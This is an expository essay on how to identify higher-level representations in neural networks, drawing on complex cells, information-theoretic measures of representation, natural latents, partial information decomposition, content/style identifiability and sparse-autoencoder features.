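# Finding higher-level representations in neural networks by what lower-level codes share

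## What makes a representation higher-level

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative values to zero) and outputs a single number, called its activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network produces the right outputs. Nobody specifies what each unit should represent, so to find out what a trained network has learned, researchers have to work backwards from its activations to the properties of the input that they encode, such as that a picture contains a dog or that one word is the opposite of another.

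A layer's activations, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is a point in the layer's activation space. A layer of 1,000 units has a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in the space is a fixed set of weights over the units. For example, if a layer of three units has the activation (2, 0, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2, which is how far the activation extends along that direction. A network can encode a property in one unit or along a direction that combines many units, and researchers usually call the encoded property a feature in either case.

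An input's low-level code is the pattern of features that are active for it. "The cat is asleep" and "le chat dort" have no word in common, so a network whose low-level features track words will give them codes with little overlap. If the network has an internal variable that takes one value for both sentences and a different value for "the cat is eating", that variable is a higher-level representation. It is invariant to language, meaning that it stays the same when the language changes, and selective, meaning that it changes when the meaning does.

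*Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks* (2017) puts invariance in symbols: a function f is invariant to a group of transformations if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group. All the shifts of an image form such a group. Some functions instead change in step with the input, by a regular rule that depends only on the transformation, and these are equivariant. Convolution, which slides one small filter across an image and records its response at each position, is the standard example; *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) sets the proof as an exercise. Shift the image three pixels to the left and the map of responses shifts three pixels to the left as well. (On a finite image this holds exactly only with a suitable convention at the edges, such as wrapping round.)

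### Simple and complex cells

The textbook example of a higher-level response built from lower-level ones comes from biology. About sixty years ago, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel identified two types of neuron, simple cells and complex cells, in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1). *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* gives the current form of the distinction. Most simple cells respond strongly to a grating, a pattern of alternating light and dark bars, only when it has the cell's preferred orientation and its bars are in the right place. A complex cell also has a preferred orientation but responds strongly across a wide range of bar positions. The position of the bars within one light-dark cycle is the grating's phase, φ, measured in degrees, so a shift of 360° gives the same picture.

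Two idealised simple cells, A and B, have the same preferred orientation and bar width, but their preferred phases differ by a quarter of a cycle. A responds to a grating at the preferred orientation with cos φ and B responds with sin φ, where φ is the grating's phase. A model complex cell squares the two outputs and adds them.

| Grating | A | B | A² + B² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred orientation, φ = 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
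| Preferred orientation, φ = 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 |
| Preferred orientation, φ = 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At right angles, any phase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair (A, B) is the low-level code, and it differs in each of the first three rows. The sum of squares is 1 in all of them, because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1 at every phase, and it drops to 0 when the grating is rotated by a right angle. Neither simple cell alone could distinguish these two orientations at every phase. For example, A outputs 0 both for an aligned grating at a phase of 90° and for a grating at right angles.

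In *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, Adelson and Bergen (1985) detected movement by squaring the outputs of two linear filters a quarter cycle apart and adding the results. The output of a single filter swings between positive and negative as a grating drifts past, so it may be zero at a given moment even while the grating moves steadily. The sum stays constant during steady motion. It is also the same for a white-black edge as for a black-white edge moving the same way.

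As φ runs from 0° to 360°, the point (A, B) moves around a circle, so the low-level code is equivariant to phase. The complex cell computes the circle's squared radius and discards the angle. No direction in the space of A and B gives a useful response that stays constant across phase, because any weighted sum of cos φ and sin φ oscillates with phase unless both weights are zero, in which case it detects nothing. So in artificial networks too, a higher-level representation need not lie along any direction in the low-level space it is computed from, and computing it may require a nonlinear step.

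The sum of squares is invariant to phase but still depends on contrast. Halving the contrast of the grating halves both filter outputs, so the sum falls from 1 to 0.25. Adelson and Bergen point out that contrast confounds their detector, and they suggest comparing several detectors, because the ratios between the detectors' responses stay fixed when contrast changes.

Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, call the idealised model of complex cells incomplete and list what it leaves out, including cells that respond less when a bar extends beyond a certain length. According to *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex*, the model's pair of filters is likely a compact mathematical description of a much larger pool of similarly oriented filters at many phases and positions.

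### Why invariance alone proves nothing

A unit that always outputs 5 is invariant to phase, language, and every other change in the input, but it represents nothing. A search that rewards only invariance will find this unit. Berkes and Wiskott faced this problem when they looked for functions of image sequences whose outputs vary as slowly as possible over time. A constant output varies the least, so they required every output to have a variance of 1.

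Less extreme versions are harder to spot. One way to make a representation of an image invariant to shifts is to average the image over all its shifted copies. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* includes an exercise to find two different images with the same average. The four-pixel strips 1100 and 1010 are an example, if pixels shifted off one end re-enter at the other. No shift turns one strip into the other, yet both average to 0.5 in every position over all four shifts. Averaging removes position, as intended, but it also removes the pattern.

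*On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) requires a representation to be selective as well as invariant, so that two images get the same representation if and only if one is a transformed copy of the other. In practice, even this condition can require too much invariance. A 6 turned through 180° is a 9, so a digit reader should tolerate a ten-degree tilt but not a half turn. *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks* argues more generally that good recognition needs invariance over carefully chosen parts of a transformation's range.

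### Four dimensions of representation

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over what counts as evidence that brain activity represents something. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts that evidence under four headings, and the scheme carries over to artificial networks with little change. In the paper's notation, s is the feature of interest, n is other features, and r is the neural response. The measures use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(x) is the uncertainty about a variable x, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. The mutual information I(x; y) is how much knowing y reduces the uncertainty about x. A vertical bar means "given", so H(r | s) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the feature is known.

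| Dimension | Meaning | Measure | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | r carries information about s | I(s; r) / H(s) | Decoding model: predict s from r |
| Specificity | changes in s account for most changes in r | I(s; r) / H(r) | Encoding model: predict r from s |
| Invariance | for a given s, r does not depend on n | 1 − I(n; r \| s) / H(r \| s) | Hold s fixed, vary n |
| Functionality | later processing uses r as its source of information about s | none; the claim is causal | Intervene on r |

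Selectivity, as used so far, is roughly their sensitivity. (In medicine, sensitivity and specificity are the true positive and true negative rates, but the words have different meanings here.) Researchers who study artificial networks usually call a decoding model a probe.

The complex cell shows how the measures behave. Let the orientation s be preferred or at right angles, with equal chance, and let the phase n be 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, also with equal chance. Add a small random jitter to every output, +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, because without any noise the invariance formula divides zero by zero for a perfect complex cell. The arithmetic then gives:

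| Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell (cos φ) | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Complex cell (sum of squares) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Constant unit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constant unit matches the complex cell on invariance and scores zero on the rest. The simple cell's invariance score of 0.57 comes entirely from the jitter and falls to 0 without it. Noise counts as variability that phase does not explain, so a noisy enough unit will look invariant to almost anything. A high invariance score therefore means little unless it is read alongside the unit's sensitivity.

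A decoding model gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, because it can miss information that the response carries. A linear model, for example, misses any information encoded nonlinearly. Pohl and colleagues conclude that comparisons between features are therefore unreliable, since the response may carry more information about the feature the decoder does worse on. Encoding models have the same weakness for specificity.

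Testing functionality requires a different kind of experiment, because a response can carry information about s, and even predict behaviour, without causing anything. Activity that spills over from a neighbouring area would be an example. In the standard positive example, from 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated monkey neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, which biased the animals' reports towards that direction. Functionality is much easier to test in artificial networks, because an experimenter can change any activation.

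All the scores depend on which features the analyst includes. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a response that tracks colour in an experiment where ripe apples are mostly red and unripe ones green. An analyst who records only ripeness will find that the response is sensitive to ripeness. If the experiment includes apples that are both green and ripe, and the analyst also records colour, the apparent sensitivity to ripeness disappears once colour is held fixed. In their limiting case, a response is active when exactly one of two binary features is present. Its sensitivity to each feature separately is 0, so the analyst will find that it represents something only after adding "exactly one of the two" to the list, which it represents perfectly.

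Researchers can disagree for a long time about whether a representation is higher-level. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items in a display, and some experiments found that this response didn't depend on low-level visual features or even on whether the items were seen or heard. Others found that the number a neuron responds to most strongly shifted with the size of the items. Pohl and colleagues leave open whether these neurons represent number or a mixture of number and size, and note that the answer may change with the task.

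### Concept cells and object neurons

Concept cells are the best-known biological candidates for representations far removed from the input. Researchers can record these neurons, which are in the human temporal lobe, in epilepsy patients who have electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. One fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, which recounts the finding, adds that written and spoken names can also trigger such responses, even though a printed name has almost nothing in common with a photograph at the level of edges or pixels.

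*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tracked 1,415 units in 17 patients. A unit here is one neuron, or a few that the electrode cannot separate. Of these units, 339 responded to at least one picture and 314 to exactly one. Only 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name of what their picture showed, so roughly three quarters of these highly selective units failed a fairly basic test of invariance. The researchers reserve the term concept cell for the 86 that passed. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells also fired more while patients recalled the item that the cell preferred, before its picture appeared.

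How selective these cells seem depends on which pictures the experimenters showed. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but did not respond to Aniston standing beside Brad Pitt. "Jennifer Aniston" was a reasonable first label for the first set of pictures, but a patient sees perhaps 150 pictures in a screening session, and no set of that size can rule out every related concept.

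Invariance also comes in degrees, and some invariances seem harder than others. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, compared four of them in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the monkey's visual system. They took ten objects and changed each one's size, position, rotation in the plane of the image, or view (rotation in depth). To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the transformations so that each produced the same total change in pixel intensity. They recorded 127 neurons in two monkeys and correlated each neuron's responses to the original objects with its responses to the altered ones.

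For small changes, the four correlations did not differ significantly. For large changes, size and position invariance held up while rotation and view invariance weakened. About 42% of neurons kept a significant correlation for size and position, compared with 28% for rotation and view. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to identify the objects from the whole population's response to the original images, then tested it on the altered ones. Its accuracy peaked about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared for size changes, about 120 milliseconds for position changes, and significantly later for rotation and view changes. The averages over single neurons peaked in a similar order, but the differences were not significant.

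Ratan Murty and Arun ran the same images through VGG-16, an artificial network for recognising objects, and treated each layer's response as a vector of activations. A late layer showed the same ordering of strength, with size and position ahead of rotation and view, but raw pixels, a model of V1 and an early layer did not. This supports their interpretation that rotation and view are harder to compute, and that the ordering is not simply present in the image.

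### Higher than what

Ratan Murty and Arun could call their comparison balanced only because they chose pixels as the low-level description. They concede that changes of equal size in pixels may be unequal in the retina or early visual cortex. Every claim that a representation is higher-level involves choosing a low-level description to compare it with. A complex cell is higher-level than simple cells but lower-level than a neuron that responds to faces. In a language model, a variable that is the same for "big" and "large" is higher-level than words, but it may add nothing to low-level features that already encode word meanings.

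A representation can be higher-level without carrying more information. Pohl and colleagues invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem by which information about s can stay the same or shrink along a causal chain but cannot grow. A sophisticated enough model can already decode an object's category from early visual areas. Representations at later stages tend to be more specific to the category and more invariant to things like the object's orientation. A successful probe on a layer is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the layer holds a higher-level representation, because a flexible enough probe might have succeeded on the pixels.

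To apply these definitions to a trained network, the analyst first decides what it means for items to share something. The analyst then records each item's low-level code, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Comparing inputs that agree in the property of interest but differ in a nuisance variable, such as language, shows which features stay the same. Grouping features can recover pools in which no member is invariant alone, like the complex cell's pair of filters. Generating new inputs to which the network responds in the same way reveals invariances that nobody thought to test for. Training a probe in one condition and testing it in another checks whether the representation carries over. Patching, which replaces part of the activation in one run with that from another, checks whether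 the network uses the representation.

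## Stating what "shared across items" means

A definition of what "the cat is asleep" and "le chat dort" share cannot depend on the wording of either. Entropy and mutual information are a good starting point because they depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on their names. When all outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so a variable with eight such outcomes has 3 bits. The mutual information of two variables is I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is entropy and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is 0 if the variables are independent, and it equals the entropy of either if one is an exact copy of the other.

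Mutual information is only an amount, though. An analyst who knows that two sentences share 2 bits still doesn't know which variable to look for in a network.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions under which a latent Λ captures exactly what items X₁, …, Xₙ have in common.

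- **Mediation:** given Λ, the items are independent. In symbols, P(X₁, …, Xₙ, Λ) = P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each item on its own determines Λ, so H(Λ | Xⱼ) = 0 for every j.

A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any region gives the temperature everywhere, and once you know the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one region doesn't help you predict the motion in a distant one.

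Suppose that an English sentence X₁ and a French sentence X₂ have the same meaning, which is equally likely to be any of four: the cat is asleep, the cat is eating, the dog is asleep, or the dog is eating. Each language has two equally likely wordings for every meaning, and the English and French writers choose their wordings independently. Each sentence then has 3 bits of entropy, 2 for the meaning and 1 for the wording, and the two sentences share only the 2 bits for the meaning.

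| Candidate for Λ | I(X₁; X₂ \| Λ) | H(Λ \| X₁) | H(Λ \| X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Which animal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole meaning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The meaning and the English wording | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first column of numbers measures how far mediation fails, and the other two measure how far redundancy fails. Only the whole meaning has zeros in all three columns. The constant satisfies redundancy perfectly, just as the constant unit in the previous section was perfectly invariant, but it fails mediation.

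Some items share information without having a natural latent. An exact natural latent over two items exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the items are independent given that common value. Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, but they don't meet this condition, because only constant functions of the two bits always agree, and the bits aren't independent given a constant. Data rarely meet the condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also define approximate versions, in which each of the zeros becomes a small error ε.

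Their central theorem is that any variable M satisfying mediation determines any variable R satisfying redundancy. With two items, X₁ and X₂, R is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and two independent quantities can always agree only if both are constant, so R has only one possible value for each value of M. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, and two natural latents over the same items determine each other.

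Wentworth and Lorell apply this to translation between two models of the world. Alice and Bob are idealised Bayesian agents who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, but each explains the connection between the two with their own latent, which satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, without knowing what his is, exactly when hers is natural. This condition is sufficient by the theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. It is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since the items are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's guarantee has to cover that case, so X₁ alone must determine her latent, and by the same reasoning so must X₂.

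The agents do have to agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂.

### A biased coin

An observer who doesn't know a coin's bias flips it 2,000 times and splits the flips into two halves. The bias is the obvious candidate for what the halves share. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because one half gives only an estimate of the bias. If the true bias is 0.6, the proportion of heads in 1,000 flips has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000), or about 0.015.

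Redundancy therefore holds better when the observer states the bias less precisely. The estimate from one half will be wrong about once in a thousand tries when rounded to the nearest 0.1, but about three quarters of the time when rounded to the nearest 0.01. However, coarse rounding discards some of what the halves have in common, so mediation is no longer exact.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a related case. Their observer thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, flips the coin 1,000 times, notes the median (heads or tails, whichever came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, the median of the first has an average of 0.058 bits of entropy left, which is the redundancy error. Most of this comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, where the median is in doubt. The theorem then implies that, given the bias, the median has at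 most about 0.12 bits of entropy left. This bound is the mediation error (zero here) plus twice the redundancy error.

Batching the flips matters because three single flips, treated as three items, have no useful natural latent. A latent that one flip determines can hold at most that flip's result, and the other two flips don't reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds also get worse as the number of items grows, so they recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones. Similarly, in a network, a property that no single low-level feature reveals may be easy to recover from each of two large groups of features.

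### Factoring many items into a hierarchy

Natural latents suit a set of items that all share the same thing. More often, some of the items share one thing and some share another. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, proposes a procedure for sorting this out:

1. List every subset of the items.
2. For each subset, define a variable containing all the information that every member has.
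3. Remove from each variable whatever a larger subset containing that one already has in common.
4. Delete the variables that are now empty, and order the rest by which subsets contain which.

His example has six items made of independent ingredients: x₁ = {U₁, A, B, C}, x₂ = {U₂, A, B, C}, x₃ = {U₃, A, B, C, D}, x₄ = {U₄, A, B, D}, x₅ = {U₅, A, B, D} and x₆ = {U₆, A}. Six items have 63 non-empty subsets. The subset {x₁, x₂, x₃} has A, B and C in common. All six items have A and the first five have B, so step 3 leaves only C. The subset {x₁, x₂} also starts with A, B and C, but {x₁, x₂, x₃} already accounts for all of them, so its variable ends up empty. Ten variables survive, which Ruthenis calls abstraction factors. He illustrates them with the stock of a toy shop:

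| Factor | Items that have it | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | all six | being a product |
| B | x₁ to x₅ | what makes a product a toy |
| C | x₁, x₂, x₃ | what makes a toy a toy car |
| D | x₃, x₄, x₅ | what makes a toy a construction toy |
| U₁ to U₆ | one each | the details of a single product |

Here x₃ is a Lego car, with both C and D, and x₆ is not a toy. If every ingredient is one bit, describing the six items separately takes 23 bits, while describing the factors takes 10 bits, the entropy of the whole set. Natural latents are a special case. For example, C is a natural latent over x₁, x₂ and x₃ when A, B and D are held fixed.

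The example also shows why a factor might be hard to interpret. "Toy" corresponds to A and B together. B is only the correction that turns "product" into "toy", so it may mean little on its own. There are also no levels that run across the whole set, since x₆ has one shared factor above its own details and x₃ has four.

Step 2 assumes that each subset has a single largest shared variable. This is true when sharing is exact, because two variables that every member determines can be combined into one that every member also determines. When sharing is approximate, the errors can accumulate, and *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offered prize money for settling whether an approximately deterministic largest variable always exists.

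### When no single part carries the answer

Ruthenis's basic procedure assumes that anything worth finding is already present in individual items. The simplest counterexample is exclusive or (XOR), as in the limiting case from Pohl and colleagues. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. If X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is their XOR, then the mutual information I(X; Z) and I(Y; Z) are both 0, but I(X, Y; Z) is 1 bit.

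Now suppose that X and Y are low-level features of a network, with 1 meaning active. The inputs with Z = 1 activate either X alone or Y alone. A search for features common to all of these inputs finds nothing, even though they all have the same Z. Counting how often each feature is active doesn't help either, because X is active for half the inputs with Z = 1 and half of those with Z = 0. Measures of feature overlap between matched inputs have the same limitation. But if a later layer computes Z as a feature, intersecting the codes at that layer will find it.

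Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced, tries to separate the ways in which several sources inform us about a target. As Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, set it out, two sources S₁ and S₂ have four kinds of information about a target T. Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) from only one, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. The parts must satisfy:

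- I(S₁, S₂; T) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn
- I(S₁; T) = Red + Un₁
- I(S₂; T) = Red + Un₂

For XOR, the left-hand sides are 1, 0 and 0, so the whole bit is synergistic if no part is negative. If both sources are copies of the target, the left-hand sides are all 1 and the whole bit is redundant.

Most cases are mixed, and in these cases the three equations cannot determine all four unknowns. They do determine the difference between synergy and redundancy: Syn − Red = I(S₁, S₂; T) − I(S₁; T) − I(S₂; T). Take the two simple cells of the previous section, with the grating's orientation as the target. Each cell alone carries 0.31 bits about orientation and the pair carries the full 1 bit, so Syn exceeds Red by 0.38 bits. Redundancy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.31 bits, and synergy from 0.38 to 0.69 bits. Even at the minimum synergy, over a third of the information about orientation is in neither cell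 alone, so even this textbook higher-level response is partly synergistic.

Choosing an answer requires a further definition, and researchers have proposed many. Lyu and colleagues give an explicit formula for two sources that satisfies all the axioms they list. The problem gets harder with more sources, since three sources give 18 parts and only 7 equations to determine them.

With three sources, the parts of the information can also add up to more than the total. Let S₁ and S₂ be independent fair bits, let S₃ be their XOR, and let the target be all three together, which has 2 bits of entropy. Any two of the sources are independent, and the target is equivalent to the pair. Most people would agree that two such sources have no redundant information about the target. So each source contributes 1 bit that neither of the others has alone, though the other two have it jointly. These three separate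 parts add up to 3 bits, but the target has only 2. Lyu and colleagues review a known counterexample in which the parts likewise exceed the total, and prove that with more than three sources no decomposition of the standard kind can be consistent across all subsets.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, reach a similar impasse from weaker assumptions. They show that a decomposition cannot have all three of the following properties:

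- no part is negative;
- information about a pair of targets equals information about the first plus information about the second given the first;
- relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.

Ordinary mutual information has all three. So a figure for "the redundant information in these features" means little unless the analyst names the measure used.

Cruder summaries avoid the problem by not attempting a full decomposition. *The many faces of multivariate information* (2026) discusses two of them. Total correlation is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the sum of each variable's entropy given all the others. For three identical fair bits, total correlation is 2 bits and dual total correlation is 1 bit. For two independent fair bits and their XOR, the values are reversed. Total correlation minus dual total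 correlation is therefore positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates, although it can be zero for a set containing both.

### Adding synergy to the hierarchy

Ruthenis handles synergy by adding a synergistic variable to the pool for each subset of items. This variable carries as much information as possible about the subset as a whole and none about any smaller part of it. He then runs the original procedure on the enlarged pool. In the XOR case, this puts Z on the list but counts some information twice. The new description takes 3 bits, although X and Y together have only 2 bits of entropy. Ruthenis calls this an unsolved problem that could be anything from fatal to a small inconvenience.

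He argues that most everyday concepts need both kinds of information. A single atom isn't enough to identify a dog, but a skull, a bark or a strand of DNA is. On his account, each of these features is synergistic with respect to its own parts, and "dog" is redundant across the features. Sentences are similar. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so no single word shows who bit whom, but a French translation of either sentence preserves it. A search that intersects words can therefore miss a variable that is a natural latent over whole sentences.

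Replies to Ruthenis's post suggest simpler treatments. One commenter would drop synergy and build the hierarchy from redundancy, accepting that the result is only approximate where synergy occurs. Ruthenis doubts that such a major feature of reality can be ignored. The same commenter also suggests recording in the model that X and Y cause Z, so that Z adds no entropy to the description, since H(Z | X, Y) = 0. This fixes the double-counting, but someone still has to search for variables that belong together, as X and Y do.

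In another reply, a commenter widens the definition of redundancy so that "dog" counts as redundant across every set of atoms large enough to identify a dog. This handles cases such as secret-sharing schemes, where any k of n people can recover a message together and any smaller group learns nothing. This definition fits the dog example best of those suggested, and Ruthenis calls a version of it more correct than his own. The commenter also notes the impossibility results for PID and suggests that decomposing the entropy of the variables, with no separate target, might be more tractable.

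An exhaustive search is still impractical, because 1,000 features have about 10³⁰¹ subsets and far more collections of subsets. Ruthenis acknowledges that a practical version would need heuristics to decide which groups to try. Checking all 499,500 pairs of features is easy, but it would miss a variable that depends on whether an odd number of three features are active, because any two of the three carry no information about it.

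Another commenter objects that no algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Ruthenis responds that he only needs to handle data with a particular structure that an algorithm could exploit. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a trained network's activations have that structure.

### When the parts change

All of these methods assume that the same low-level variables carry the higher-level one in every sample. The glider in Conway's Game of Life shows how this can fail. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. It fits in a three-by-three square, so after twelve steps it occupies none of its original cells. The higher-level variable "there is a glider" stays true throughout, but no fixed set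 of cells carries it.

Averaging over many samples makes the problem worse, because each cell is part of the glider only briefly. Convolution solves this problem only because its designer knew in advance that patterns move. In language, the subject of a sentence may be the second word or the ninth, and the same idea may appear as a noun or a verb. An analyst who doesn't know which changes to allow for has to search over possible correspondences between low-level variables as well as over subsets of them. Tracking which variables change together over time can narrow the search. In an otherwise empty grid, this at least identifies the cells along the glider's path.

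### Content and style

Paired data can avoid the search through subsets. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) assume that a smooth invertible function generates each observation, x = f(c, s), from two kinds of hidden variables, content c and style s. Each observation is paired with another, x′ = f(c, s′), which has the same content but differs in some of the style variables. For example, the pair could be a photograph and the same photograph with different colours.

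They then train an encoder g, a function from observations to vectors, to make g(x) and g(x′) as close as possible while keeping the entropy of g(x) as high as possible. This is an idealised form of contrastive learning, which researchers have also used to train feature dictionaries. The encoder has to drop any style variable that can change, to keep g(x) and g(x′) close, but it also has to keep all of the content, because high entropy rules out discarding it or mapping every input to the same vector. Under the theorem, the best encoder recovers the content c up to an invertible function, meaning that g(x) = h(c) for some invertible h.

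That leaves considerable freedom. If the content consists of an object's shape and size, the encoder may return two numbers that each mix shape with size. It identifies the content as a block, but not the separate variables inside it. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- the content is exactly the same in both members of a pair;
- every style variable has some chance of changing;
- the probability distributions are smooth enough;
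- the encoder's output has as many dimensions as the content;
- training finds the best encoder, with unlimited data.

Style can depend on content. In practice, the second assumption is the easiest to violate without noticing. If every English sentence in a set of translations is as formal or informal as its French partner, then formality counts as content.

Daunhawer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, relax the setting by allowing a different generating function for each member of the pair, as with a picture and its caption. Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allow more than two views, each of which depends on only some of the hidden variables, and show how to recover the block of hidden variables shared by any given subset of views. This is close to step 2 of Ruthenis's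 procedure. Under Yao and colleagues' assumptions, views built like x₁, x₂ and x₃ would yield A, B and C together, again up to an invertible function.

Content differs from a natural latent. Suppose two paired photographs differ slightly in brightness, but their brightnesses are correlated. Brightness is then style, and the encoder discards it, but the photographs are still dependent given the content, so mediation fails. Redundancy always holds, because the generating functions are invertible and so each view alone determines the content. The theorems therefore don't cover an XOR between views. The encoder can still compute an XOR within one view, since it can be any smooth function of the whole view.

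### From data to trained networks

These theorems are about variables in data, or in idealised models of data, and don't establish that a trained network represents those variables. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary of one part of the world that is sufficient for predicting another. They cite evidence that different networks converge on similar representations, but they don't prove that training leads to this result.

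Even where their theorem applies, it guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent may be X₁ itself, which determines hers only in the sense that a photograph determines what is in it. A layer that copied the English sentence would satisfy the theorem without representing the meaning separately from the wording.

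## Describing the low-level code first

Finding what inputs share requires a list of variables to search through, and a trained network doesn't come with one. Researchers have described the low-level code using single neurons, attention heads, directions, regions of activation space and the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The choice matters because a property captured by one variable in one description may be spread over hundreds in another.

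### Choosing a unit

The simplest way to describe the low-level code is by the activity of single neurons. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so neurons have a role in the computation that arbitrary directions don't. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron responds to both cats and cars, a picture of a cat and a picture of a car will both activate it, and an analyst may look for a shared property that isn't there.

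*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests how well single neurons in language models can be described. Another language model described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, using the passages that activated it most. Working only from that description, it then tried to sort 20 new passages into the ten that activated the neuron and the ten that didn't. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the descriptions reached only 0.565 in a small ordinary network. They reached 0.866 in a network that allowed only a few neurons to be active at once, compared with 0.667 in an equally wide network without that limit. So researchers can build networks whose neurons make a good low-level code, but this doesn't help with existing networks.

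An attention head is a part of a language model that copies information from one position in the text to another. Heads are useful for studying where information moves, such as which earlier name the model draws information from when it processes "she". But a head outputs a whole vector, which can carry many properties at once, so you can't tell what two sentences have in common just from knowing that the same head is active for both.

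A direction in activation space can correspond to a single neuron or capture a property spread over many neurons. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, clustered the activations of an early layer of an image classifier and took one direction from each cluster. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were to each other. The directions scored higher than the neurons, even when built from only the lower-scoring half of the neurons. Choosing directions is difficult because activation space has infinitely many, and different clustering methods pick different ones.

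Regions of activation space can reflect an activation's magnitude, which directions leave out. If a layer's neurons set negative values to zero, each on-off pattern of those neurons corresponds to a region within which the layer computes a linear function. Doubling an activation preserves its direction but may push a later neuron past its threshold, which changes the region and possibly the output. However, 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns. A single region may also represent a combination such as "duck on a sunny day", and there is no established way to separate the duck from the weather.

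### More features than dimensions

SAE features are also directions. The argument for them starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't at right angles. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart, as with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along its direction and replacing a negative value with zero.

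| Active features | Activation | Extent along d₁, d₂, d₃ | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| d₁ and d₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active. When two are active, both readings are half what they should be, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

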